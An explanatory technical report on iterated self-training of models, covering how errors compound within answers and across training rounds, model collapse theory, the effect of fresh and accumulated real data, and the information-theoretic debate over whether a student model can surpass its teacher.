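# Error compounding in iterated self-training, and whether a trained model can surpass its teacher

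## The training loop, its terms, and what surpassing a teacher can mean

Self-training means training a machine-learning model, or its successor, on data that the model produced or labelled. Engineers have studied it since the 1960s, mostly to reduce the need for hand-labelled examples. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also use it because expert human data is scarce and expensive, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). Human feedback may also carry too little information once a model is roughly as good as the people who give it.

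One worry about iterated self-training is that each model will learn its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts, then pass them on to the next model along with new ones. But researchers also report models that surpass their teachers. Examining each step of the process helps explain how both can happen.

### One round of the loop

The teacher is the model, person or group whose outputs or labels a new model trains on. The student is the new model. One round runs like this:

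1. Developers give the teacher a batch of inputs, say maths problems, and the teacher writes answers.
2. They may amplify those answers. Amplification means getting better answers from a fixed model by spending more on each: search, many samples and a vote, tools, or splitting the task into parts.
3. A verifier may judge the answers, and the rejected ones drop out. The verifier can be a rule, a program, a proof checker, a person or another model.
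4. Developers train the student on what is left. If the student learns to give directly the answers that the teacher gave, with or without amplification, the step is called distillation.
5. The student becomes the teacher, and the next round starts.

How the loop handles old data also matters. Under replacement, the student of round t trains only on Dₜ, the data from that round. Under accumulation, it trains on the original real data, D₀, and on D₁ through Dₜ, so the real data always stays in the training set.

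Steps 2 and 3 are optional, but a loop without them achieves little. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. If a classifier labels every unlabelled example at once and a new classifier trains on all the examples, the new one performs just like the old one. Practitioners therefore keep only the labels the classifier is most confident about. A low confidence threshold lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score that is based on a small labelled sample and may be biased.

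Real loops differ mainly in what they do at those two steps. In the simplest loop, the student trains on the teacher's unfiltered output. Experiments on model collapse, in which models lose rare cases, variety and accuracy over successive rounds, often run this loop on purpose. Training on web crawls can create a diluted version by accident, because model-written text ends up online and then in later training sets.

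Another loop trains on voted answers. The teacher answers each question many times, the most common answer wins, and the student trains on the winner. Voting can help a good deal before any retraining: Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite an earlier result in which it added 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It works when the wrong answers scatter. When the model lacks a fact, every sample tends to fail the same way, and the wrong answer then enters the training data with a majority behind it. Such an error, one that the loop's verifier accepts as correct, is a blind spot. (Here the vote does the verifier's job.)

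A loop on checked answers replaces the vote with an outside test. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, runs the code, or checks the proof, and only answers that pass enter the training data. The closely related reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model for answers that an automatic check accepts. The model still writes all of its own training material but does not judge it. The check can still miss errors, such as a faulty derivation that ends in the correct number.

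A loop is closed if the model both supplies the answers and judges them, so the voted loop is closed and the checked loop is not. Yang and colleagues use "closed-loop lifecycle" differently, to mean an automated process, which can include outside verifiers and even separate teacher models. A teacher can also just grade text rather than write it, as with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages described in their survey. Its makers had the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct score documents, then trained a classifier on those scores to pick out pages of educational value.

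### Two things called compounding error

The phrase "compounding error" covers two different processes, and arguments about one often get borrowed for the other.

Errors can compound within a single answer, because a language model writes piece by piece and each piece depends on the ones before. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that such models are therefore bound to fail on long outputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) spell out similar assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*: each step is right with the same probability p, steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. The longest run that succeeds with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that gives about 69 steps at 99%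 accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. So the formula that supports LeCun's argument also implies that small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer runs.

The assumptions do not hold for real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a small dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when answering without written reasoning, even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals in the conversation history, later accuracy dropped further, even for larger models. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show this effect.

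It is less clear how far the true curve departs from pᵗ, and in which direction. Arbuzov and colleagues expect accuracy to decline more slowly than pᵗ, because only a small share of the words in a text carry a risk of error. They base this on a synthesis of other people's results, and concede that nobody has measured the relevant quantities together on one benchmark. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a steeper decline on repetitive tasks. Accuracy stayed near perfect on short sequences and then fell faster than exponentially as they grew longer, for all 19 combinations of model and task. This may not directly contradict Arbuzov and colleagues, because repetitive tasks are an unusual kind of text. Splitting a task into tiny steps does not reliably solve the problem either. *LEAD* (2026) finds that when each step is done in complete isolation, a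 local slip becomes irreversible.

Robotics met the same problem earlier, in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. A small slip takes the robot somewhere the expert never went, and there it has nothing to copy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a 2010 bound by Ross and Bagnell: if the learner errs with probability ε at each step of a task H steps long, its shortfall against the expert is at most of the order of εH², and never more than H. A standard remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the learner actually reached, adds those labels to the old data and retrains, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes. (The 2020 paper shows that in the worst case this does no better than plain copying.)

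DAgger trains in rounds, accumulating data and using an outside teacher, and its rounds are meant to reduce the errors within each run. That is reason enough to doubt that error compounding within a run and error compounding across rounds are the same process.

Errors pass between rounds through the training data. The student learns a mistake from that data, so the mistake is present before the student writes its first word. A model that is never retrained can be affected only by errors within an answer, while a classifier trained on its own one-word labels can be affected only by errors between rounds. The two kinds of error are connected at step 1 of the loop, where a long answer containing a mistake may become training data. But the t in pᵗ counts steps in an answer, and the formula doesn't justify replacing it with the number of rounds. The formula also assumes that mistakes are never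 repaired, and voting and checking are meant to break that assumption. Whether a student can surpass its teacher depends on the errors that pass between rounds.

### What counts as surpassing

The usual measure is pass@1, the average share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

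In the invented example below, developers train a student on a teacher's most common answer to each of four problems. On problems A to C, the teacher's wrong answers vary, so the correct answer wins the vote. On D, the teacher is right one time in five but gives the same wrong answer half the time, so that wrong answer wins.

| | Teacher, one sample | Teacher, vote over 100 samples | Student, one sample |
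|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Problem C | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Problem D | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| pass@10 | 97% | 75% | 75% |
| Samples per answer | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Whether the student has surpassed its teacher depends on the measure. The student is better on pass@1, by 65% to 40%, but much worse on pass@10, because the teacher occasionally solves D and the student never does. Compared with the teacher using its vote, the student is somewhat less accurate but needs only a hundredth of the computation per answer. A student at 75% would match the voting teacher's accuracy with that same saving, which would be an achievement and is often the whole purpose of distillation. Still, the student has solved no problem that the teacher couldn't. Researchers dispute whether training on checked answers ever does more than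 trade a lower pass@10 for a higher pass@1 and less computation per answer.

A stronger claim is that the student solves tasks the teacher never solves. This is hard to establish because the teacher is only tested on a finite number of attempts. A teacher that solves a problem once in 200 tries on average will fail 100 tries in a row about 61% of the time. If a student then solves the problem, it may have learned something new, or it may only have become more likely to produce a solution the teacher could already produce.

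Surpassing the people who wrote the data is a separate matter. It could mean doing better than the average contributor, the best one, or the pooled judgement of all of them, which are very different standards. Testing it also requires a measure of correctness other than those people's own answers. If their labels define what is correct, a student that rightly disagrees with a mistaken label is marked wrong. Games and formal proofs avoid this problem because their rules determine who won or whether a proof is valid.

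Anyone claiming that a student beat its teacher also has to state which teacher it was, what budget and tools the teacher had, and which measure was used. In the table, the student beats the bare teacher but loses when the teacher can use majority voting. The kind of help matters as well as the amount. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could manage no more than a handful of steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its version with written reasoning, completed more than 100. Majority voting lengthened the runs only marginally.

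### Origins, and two expectations

The idea goes back at least to Scudder (1965), *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, which analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown fixed pattern. The machine converges to the best possible detector when it has a teacher but not when it learns from its own output, though Scudder found that it performs almost as well in practice. Thirty years later, Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied such a loop to words with two meanings. From 7,538 unlabelled occurrences of "plant", he labelled 188, marking those near "life" as living plants and those near "manufacturing" as factories. A classifier trained on these examples, labelled the rest, kept the labels above a confidence threshold, and trained again until the labels stopped changing. Across twelve words, with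 dictionary definitions as the starting clues, the loop reached 94.8% accuracy, against 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. The loop rose to 96.5% when Yarowsky added the rule that a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document. The classifier trained on hand-labelled examples did not have that rule, so the narrow win is better evidence for the value of the extra information than for self-training.

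This early work already gave grounds for pessimism. Yarowsky let labels lapse when confidence in them fell, and most early mistakes corrected themselves, but he warned that some strong clues could become "entrenched" for the wrong meaning. Amini and colleagues report later work on "snowball effects", in which one wrong label leads to others. Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, proved that a modified version improves its objective every round until the objective levels off. But that objective measures how well the classifier's predictions fit the current labels, and the classifier assigned those labels itself, except for the original hand-made ones, which the algorithm never overwrites. The objective can therefore improve steadily even when the classifier's labels are wrong. The pessimistic expectation is that each student inherits its teacher's errors and adds its own,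 and that a loop trained only on its own output can at best maintain its accuracy.

Yang and colleagues expect the opposite. They present a vision, which should be read as such, in which each round builds on the gains of the last, people are needed only to start the process, and the model may in time go beyond human-level intelligence. This assumes that the answers used to train the student are better than the ones the teacher ordinarily gives, so that the next teacher starts from a higher level. That premise is more modest than the vision and can be tested. If a vote or the model's own judgement can keep providing these better answers, closed loops can improve. If only an outside check can, how far a loop gets will depend on how good the check is.

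## Theory: how errors grow when each model copies the last

Most of the mathematics on self-training concerns the simplest loop, in which each model trains on its teacher's unfiltered output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting damage "model collapse" and describes it as irreversible.

A student can differ from its teacher for three reasons. It trains on only a finite sample of the teacher's output. Its model class, meaning the range of patterns its design can represent, may be too narrow for the data. And the training procedure may fail to find the best fit within that class.

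A model class that is too narrow introduces most of its error in the first round. If developers fit a single bell curve to data with two humps, the fit is poor however much data they have, but a second bell curve fitted to plentiful samples from the first will reproduce it. Faulty optimisation and finite sampling can both add new error in every round. Much of the theory isolates sampling error because it occurs even when the model class is right and training is perfect.

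### How a rare word disappears

Suppose each model learns only by counting. It reads 1,000 words written by the previous model, records each word's share of the total, and writes new text with the same shares. A word with probability 0.001 should appear about once, but has a (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the new model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it.

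On average, the word's share in the next round equals its share in this one, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale. But the share moves up and down at random, and once it reaches 0% or 100% it can't move again. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that it always ends at one of those two values. A word that starts with share p has probability p of becoming the only word left; otherwise it disappears.

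Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of lasting ten rounds, while a word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds. When the data follow a bell curve, their spread shrinks towards zero over roughly as many rounds as there are samples per round. Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly frequent words and phrases might survive a very large number of rounds, if real training comes close to this ideal kind of estimation.

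A consistent bias changes a model's output much faster than random drift does. Developers often sample from language models at a "temperature" below 1, which favours likely words by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling. Suppose every teacher generates text at temperature 0.9 and every student learns that output perfectly. A word that starts out 1,000 times rarer than the most common word will be about 400 million times rarer after ten rounds. More data can't prevent this, because the example already assumes perfect learning.

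### Adding fresh data in every round

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work out what happens to the counting model when some real data keeps arriving. In round t the model trains on nₜ samples. A share aₜ is fresh real data and the previous model wrote the rest. The risk Rₜ is the average squared distance between the model's word probabilities and the true ones, and R₀ is the risk of the first model, which trained on n₀ real samples. They prove that

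Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ) R₀ + ((nₜ − 1)/nₜ) (1 − aₜ)² Rₜ₋₁

The first term is new sampling error. It equals the risk a model would have if all nₜ samples were real, so it falls as the sample grows. The second term is inherited error. Only the synthetic share of the data carries the previous model's mistakes, which scales them by 1 − aₜ. Risk is a squared distance, so this factor is squared. The remaining factor, (nₜ − 1)/nₜ, is a small correction. It arises because a model that has drifted has, on average, lost some variety, so its samples scatter slightly less.

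With 1,000 samples in every round, the formula gives these risks, as multiples of R₀:

| Fresh real data per round | After ten rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10.8 | 334 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 48 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A model trained on a single real sample would have a risk of 1,000 R₀. This fits the earlier result, because the loop without fresh data ends with one word, and the chance that it ends with a given word equals that word's true probability. With fresh data, the risk levels off at a value that depends on the share of fresh data. A small share makes little difference over ten rounds but a large difference over thousands.

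No row falls below 1, so at a fixed sample size, later models can't beat the first one, even when half of their data is new and real. This is because the training data is replaced at each step, so each student loses the real examples that earlier students trained on, except for what the previous model retained of them.

Increasing the sample size over the rounds can bring the risk to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that if the real share never drops below some positive level, it is enough for the sample size to grow without limit. If the real share itself shrinks towards zero, it is enough that the shares aₜ have an infinite sum over all rounds while the terms 1/nₜ have a finite one. A real share of 1/t with t² samples satisfies both conditions. In round 100 that means 10,000 samples, of which 100 are real, so the supply of new real data must keep growing even as its share falls. With no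 new real data, larger synthetic samples can keep the risk close to R₀ but never take it below.

### One real example per round

A result published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 seems to require much less. Its preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the counting model. When each model is trained only on the previous model's output by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, the martingale argument applies again and the models collapse. Adding a single outside data point in each round can prevent this, even as the number of synthetic points in the round approaches infinity.

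Surprisingly, one outside point per round matters even among millions of synthetic points. With M synthetic points per round, random sampling error has a variance of about 1/M, and the outside point pulls the parameters back towards the truth by an amount that is also about 1/M. A larger M weakens the drift and the pull equally, so the balance between them stays the same. A single point would become negligible in a one-off estimate, but over thousands of rounds the outside points keep pulling towards the truth, while the sampling errors point in random directions.

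But a model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. One of their examples estimates the average of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. With one real observation per round, the estimate ends up about as accurate as an average of two real observations, however many synthetic points each round includes. Similarly, in the recursion from Bakshi and Chakraborty, one real sample in 1,000 reduces the limiting risk from 1,000 R₀ to 334 R₀, which still leaves a very bad model.

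The paper's publicity also made broader claims than the preprint. King's College London wrote in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect of outside data depends on the model and on where the data comes from. They also show that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values over others, can prevent collapse without any outside data, though it fails in the Poisson example. King's College London reports similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the group hopes to test larger ones. Foffano notes, in an article also titled *Lost in Retraining*, that the models in the proof differ from realistic neural networks.

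### Keeping the old data

Accumulation is another defence, and it needs no new real data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analyse it in linear regression, where a model predicts an output as a weighted sum of d input features. They start with T real examples whose outputs contain random noise of variance σ². The first model trains on these examples, then generates training data for the next model by predicting outputs for the same inputs and adding fresh noise of the same variance.

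When the features are independent and equally scaled, the first model has an expected test error of σ²d/(T − d − 1). Earlier work had shown that the error of the nth model under replacement is n times as large. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that under accumulation the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The ith batch makes up 1/i of the accumulated data when it is added, so its noise affects the fitted weights in proportion to 1/i and the squared error in proportion to 1/i².

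A third scheme discards the old data but makes each synthetic batch larger, so that the ith model trains on as many examples as it would under accumulation. Its multiplier is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but has no ceiling:

| Error relative to the first model | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replacement with growing batches | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
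| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The size of the training set explains much of the benefit, but the error stays bounded only if the original data is kept.

Although the error is bounded, every model after the first is worse than the one before it, and the error ends up 64% higher than at the start. Anyone who wanted the most accurate model would stop after the first, which also needed the least data and computation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues still say that accumulation avoids model collapse, because their theory defines collapse as error that grows without bound. Bakshi and Chakraborty define it as any limiting risk above R₀, and by that definition the accumulating regression does collapse. This difference in definition explains much of the apparent disagreement over whether collapse is inevitable. Their findings largely agree, since Bakshi and Chakraborty also find that, for the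 counting model, accumulation limits the damage at a fixed batch size but leaves later models worse than the first.

The regression result also depends on the fresh noise in each batch of teacher labels, which causes all of the added error. A student fitted to its teacher's exact predictions would recover the same weights, so the error would not grow from one generation to the next.

### What synthetic data does to scaling laws

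Even one round of synthetic data could matter a great deal if it changed how much a model improves with more data. Developers plan large training runs using scaling laws, formulas in which a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to these laws when a model wrote the data.

They assume that the items to be learned, such as words or skills, follow a power law in which the ith most common item has probability proportional to 1/i^β, with β greater than 1. Their basic student only memorises, so it answers correctly on items it has seen and fails on all others. When it is trained on T real samples, its error is roughly T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β. If β = 3/2, c is one third, so eight times as much data halves the error.

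When a teacher trained on T₀ real samples generates the student's data, the rarest items are missing because the teacher never saw them in training. The student's error becomes roughly T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), and the second term stays the same however much data the teacher generates. With β = 3/2 and constant factors ignored, a teacher trained on a million samples leaves a minimum error of 0.01. A billion synthetic samples then give an error of about 0.011, while a billion real ones would give 0.001. If T₀ stays the same from one round to the next, each further round adds another T₀^(−c), so the minimum error is about 0.1 after ten rounds. Cutting off unlikely words when the teacher generates text, a common practice, limits what the student can learn in the same way.

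In this model, adding a little real data eventually makes the error fall again. If a proportion π of a training set of size T is real, the error stays on a plateau until the set is large enough for the real part to cover the missing items, then falls as (πT)^(−c). A smaller π only lengthens the plateau. Dohmatob and colleagues add that the effect is weaker when an item can have more than one right answer.

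Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. They again use linear regression, but the synthetic examples follow slightly different weights from the real ones. The student trains on a mixture of the two, and the dataset grows while the synthetic share p and the mismatch between the two sets of weights stay fixed. As the dataset grows without limit, the student's weights approach a blend of the real and synthetic weights, and its squared error approaches p² times that of a student trained on synthetic data alone. Reweighting the examples removes this remaining error only if the weight given to the synthetic examples shrinks to zero.

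The results differ because the synthetic data is incomplete in one paper and wrong in the other. In *A Tale of Tails*, the teacher's examples are all correct but leave out rare items, so real data can fill the gaps. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic examples are wrong in a consistent direction, and the student has no way to identify them. The second result applies beyond AI-written data. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from the test data, so careless human labelling would have the same effect.

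The word "strong" can also mislead about the size of the effect. The floor is one ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic training when 1% of the data is synthetic, and a quarter of it when 50% is. Larger training sets help until the error nears that floor, which may be far too low for a developer to notice if the teacher is good and the synthetic share is small. *Strong Model Collapse* includes experiments on small language models that support the theory. At larger scale, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that one round of training on synthetic data does not necessarily hurt, although mixtures containing textbook-style synthetic text did notably worse on some kinds of test text. This is roughly what one would expect if the mismatch causes the harm, rather than the fact that the data is synthetic.

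The training procedure matters too. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that a permanent error floor also appears when a model trains on mixed real and synthetic data using stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural network training. With a simple two-stage training procedure, the excess error goes to zero.

### When a model's own output comes back

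The theorems so far describe averages over random samples. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) considers a worst case instead. It builds on a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known class of languages. In each round, the adversary reveals a valid string and the generator produces a string. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid and new. The paper adds replay, which lets the adversary also reveal anything the generator produced earlier, including its mistakes.

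The generator cannot always protect itself by ignoring every example that matches one of its earlier outputs. The adversary may reveal one real example and then only the generator's own outputs, so the generator learns nothing more. The generator may also produce a string by luck that later appears as a real example, and would then wrongly ignore it.

Whether replay does lasting harm depends on what counts as success:

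- If a fixed number of distinct examples must suffice for every language in the class, replay does no harm. Racca and colleagues restrict what the generator may produce during an initial phase, after which it needs no more examples than before.
- If the number may depend on the language, replay can make success impossible, even for a class whose languages can be listed one by one.
- If success only has to come eventually, after the adversary has revealed the whole language, replay does no harm for classes that can be listed. It can defeat the generator on larger ones.
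- If the generator must commit to an entire language from the class, and the adversary may then replay any string in it, replay can cause failure even in a finite class.

The last case is the closest to releasing a model for public use, because other people can then fill the web with anything the model can write. But the game has no probabilities or error rates, and its generator may have unlimited computing power, so the game can't be used to predict how fast a real model would degrade. A generator can also win by continuing to produce new strings from one narrow part of the language, although by most definitions its output would have collapsed. The result is best read as showing when a system can, in principle, avoid being misled by its own mistakes.

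### Where practice departs from the theorems

None of the loops above filters the teacher's outputs for quality. The martingale argument in the counting model depends on this, because it requires the student's data to have, on average, the same make-up as the teacher's beliefs. A verifier that rejects more wrong answers than right ones shifts the student's data towards right answers, while one that prefers common phrasing speeds up the loss of rare words. Bakshi and Chakraborty acknowledge that new information can also enter the loop through human feedback, which their mixture of real and synthetic samples doesn't cover.

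The theorems also keep the model class fixed, whereas developers usually train a larger or differently designed model in the next round. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that mismatched synthetic data generally harms larger models more, but that this trend can reverse beyond a certain size relative to the data. Real language models also generalise, which the counting model can't do. Even a counting model would never give a word zero probability if a small amount were added to every count, so a lost word could return. But it would return at a rate set by the designer's default, and its original frequency would still be lost. Jangjoo and colleagues make a similar point about regularisation, the use of penalties that favour simpler models. It can prevent collapse, but it emphasises biases in the algorithm, whereas maximum likelihood amplifies biases in the starting data.

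Finally, most of the results assume that developers mix real and synthetic data without distinguishing them. Developers often know where some of their data came from, or can try to detect model-written text, but deleting the synthetic part may make the model worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples per round and 10% fresh data, a perfect filter would leave 100 real samples. A student trained on those alone has a risk of 10 R₀, about twice the limit for the unfiltered mixture, because the synthetic samples carried information from earlier real data. If developers instead keep every real sample they find, they have 2,000 after ten rounds and a risk of 0.5 R₀, better than the first model. That requires telling real from synthetic data, which Bakshi and Chakraborty's analysis implies gets harder as models improve. No detector can do better than chance when a model's output has the same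 distribution as real text.

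## Theory: the argument that a closed loop adds no information

The results in the last section apply to students that copy their teachers without any selection. A more general argument covers every closed loop, including those in which a model votes on its answers or grades them. The argument is that such a loop can never add to a model's information about the world, because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory.

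### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose that X affects Z only through Y. For example, a witness (Y) sees an event (X), and a reporter who wasn't there (Z) writes up the witness's account. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A reporter whose only source is one witness can't write an article that contains more information about the event than the witness had. The reporter may write more clearly than the witness speaks, or may garble the account.

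In a training loop, let W stand for the facts about the world, Mₜ for the model in round t, and Dₜ for the data it writes. If the loop is closed, Dₜ depends on W only through Mₜ, and the next model is built from nothing except Mₜ, Dₜ and random noise. Therefore

I(W;Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(W;Mₜ)

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a study of models that train themselves, and *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) both derive the limit this way. The limit applies to any method of generating, filtering or training, over any number of rounds, as long as no other information about W enters the loop.

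*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* adds that small samples and limited model capacity usually lose some information, so performance declines over the rounds. The loss is plausible, but the decline doesn't follow from it, because a loop can lose information and still become more accurate. A model that answers every yes/no question wrongly has as much information about the answers as one that is always right, since reversing its answers would recover them all.

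The argument also requires that no outside information enter the loop, which is a stricter condition than it looks. A loop that trains on voted answers to newly written maths problems takes in the problems, whose wording may carry information about the world. Developers who keep the model version that scores best on a test also add information about the test's answers.

### Copying changes nothing

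Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start from the training objective instead. Language models usually train to minimise log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. If the teacher's output has distribution Q and the student's has distribution R, the student's average loss is

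H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the randomness in the teacher's output, which the student can't change. D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between Q and R. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible student is an exact copy. A real student will differ from its teacher because of sampling noise or imperfect training, but nothing in the objective makes that difference an improvement.

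Zenil and colleagues conclude that improvement needs a criterion other than agreement with the model's own output, such as a proof checker, a measurement or the rules of a game. People don't have to supply that criterion, because a fully autonomous system could detect its errors by running its own experiments. They dispute the idea that models which write their successors' training data have already started the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good described in the 1960s. They say their conclusion would be refuted by a system that was trained only to match its own output and still kept making externally verified progress across changing fields.

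The current version of their paper corrects two claims that they consider too strong. The first was that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed level. A share that shrinks to zero can be enough if it shrinks slowly, as Bakshi and Chakraborty also found. In the paper's simple model, an outside share of 1/(t + 2) in round t, counting from t = 0, eventually removes all of the initial error, while a share of 1/(t + 2)² permanently leaves half of it. The second correction concerns a built-in preference for short explanations, which may help a learner find a pattern in its data, but the data-processing inequality still applies.

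A small experiment accompanies the argument. A hidden rule generates a string of binary digits, and a program that searches a list of candidate rules sees the first eight. It then adds one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. Zenil and colleagues ran this for 48 hidden rules:

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Hidden rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 1 of 48 |
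| The true digit at a random position | 99% | 42 of 48 |
| The true digit where the leading candidates disagreed most | 100% | 48 of 48 |

In all three versions, the rule the program chose fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency could not show which loop was learning. Two of the loops received true digits and the other received none, so the outcome was nearly inevitable and illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

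The copying argument also leaves out many closed loops. If a loop keeps some answers and drops others, the student's target is a reweighted version of Q, which the best student reproduces. Zenil and colleagues argue that whatever chose the weights should get the credit for any improvement. But the model can choose the weights itself, for example by voting, and the copying argument doesn't rule out that the reweighted answers are better. The data-processing inequality still applies to such a loop, but it limits information, which is different from accuracy.

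### The reply from computing costs

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Anyone who could run that program would have nothing left to learn about chess once they knew the rules, but nobody can run it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength with networks of tens of millions of parameters. The classical measures seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, a conclusion Finzi and colleagues consider absurd.

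Their alternative measure, epiplexity, gives the observer a time limit T. Among all programs that can run within that limit, take the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data X with the program's help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure this observer can learn from it. The remaining term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random. A series of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while the string 010101… has little of either. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

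One test of epiplexity used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. Models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. They learned this quickly under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling as they trained, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules take almost the same program and the same amount of computing to run, so computation can create structure worth learning or just noise.

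The same reasoning applies to synthetic data. A model's text is sampled using pseudorandom numbers, so it is a fixed function of the model, the prompt and a short seed. By classical measures, it adds almost no information beyond these inputs. A student with limited computing power may still learn things from the text that it couldn't have worked out from the original data. Finzi and colleagues advise producing such data by processes that are hard to reverse, because easily reversed ones leave little to discover.

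Predicting text can also require inferences that writing it did not, which challenges the idea that imitation can at best match its source. A crime novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the name before the text reveals it has to infer it from the clues. In one experiment, a program generated sequences from a table of probabilities, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to infer the missing probabilities from each sequence, which the generating program never had to do. This seriously limits the copying argument when the teacher is a person or a different kind of program. It probably matters less when a language model trains a successor of the same design, because the teacher writes by predicting and so already makes the inferences its text requires.

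### Whether the reply answers the argument

Finzi and colleagues measure the structure that a limited observer can extract from data, rather than information about the world, and they don't claim that the data-processing inequality is false. Zenil and colleagues accept much of the point about computation. In one of their examples, a fixed string of n digits contains a single 1 at an unknown position, and the learner can inspect only some of the digits. With 1,024 positions, inspecting one gives about 0.01 bits of information about the position of the 1 on average, inspecting half gives 5.5, and inspecting all of them gives the full 10.

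The two papers use self-play for opposite purposes. Finzi and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a closed system that learned a great deal. For Zenil and colleagues, a chess or Go program that learns from its own games isn't closed, because the rules, not the player, determine who won. Both descriptions work. The games only reveal the consequences of the rules if the rules count as part of the system from the start, but every result is a new signal if they count as an external source of feedback. As this report uses the term, AlphaZero's loop is not closed, because the model doesn't score its own games.

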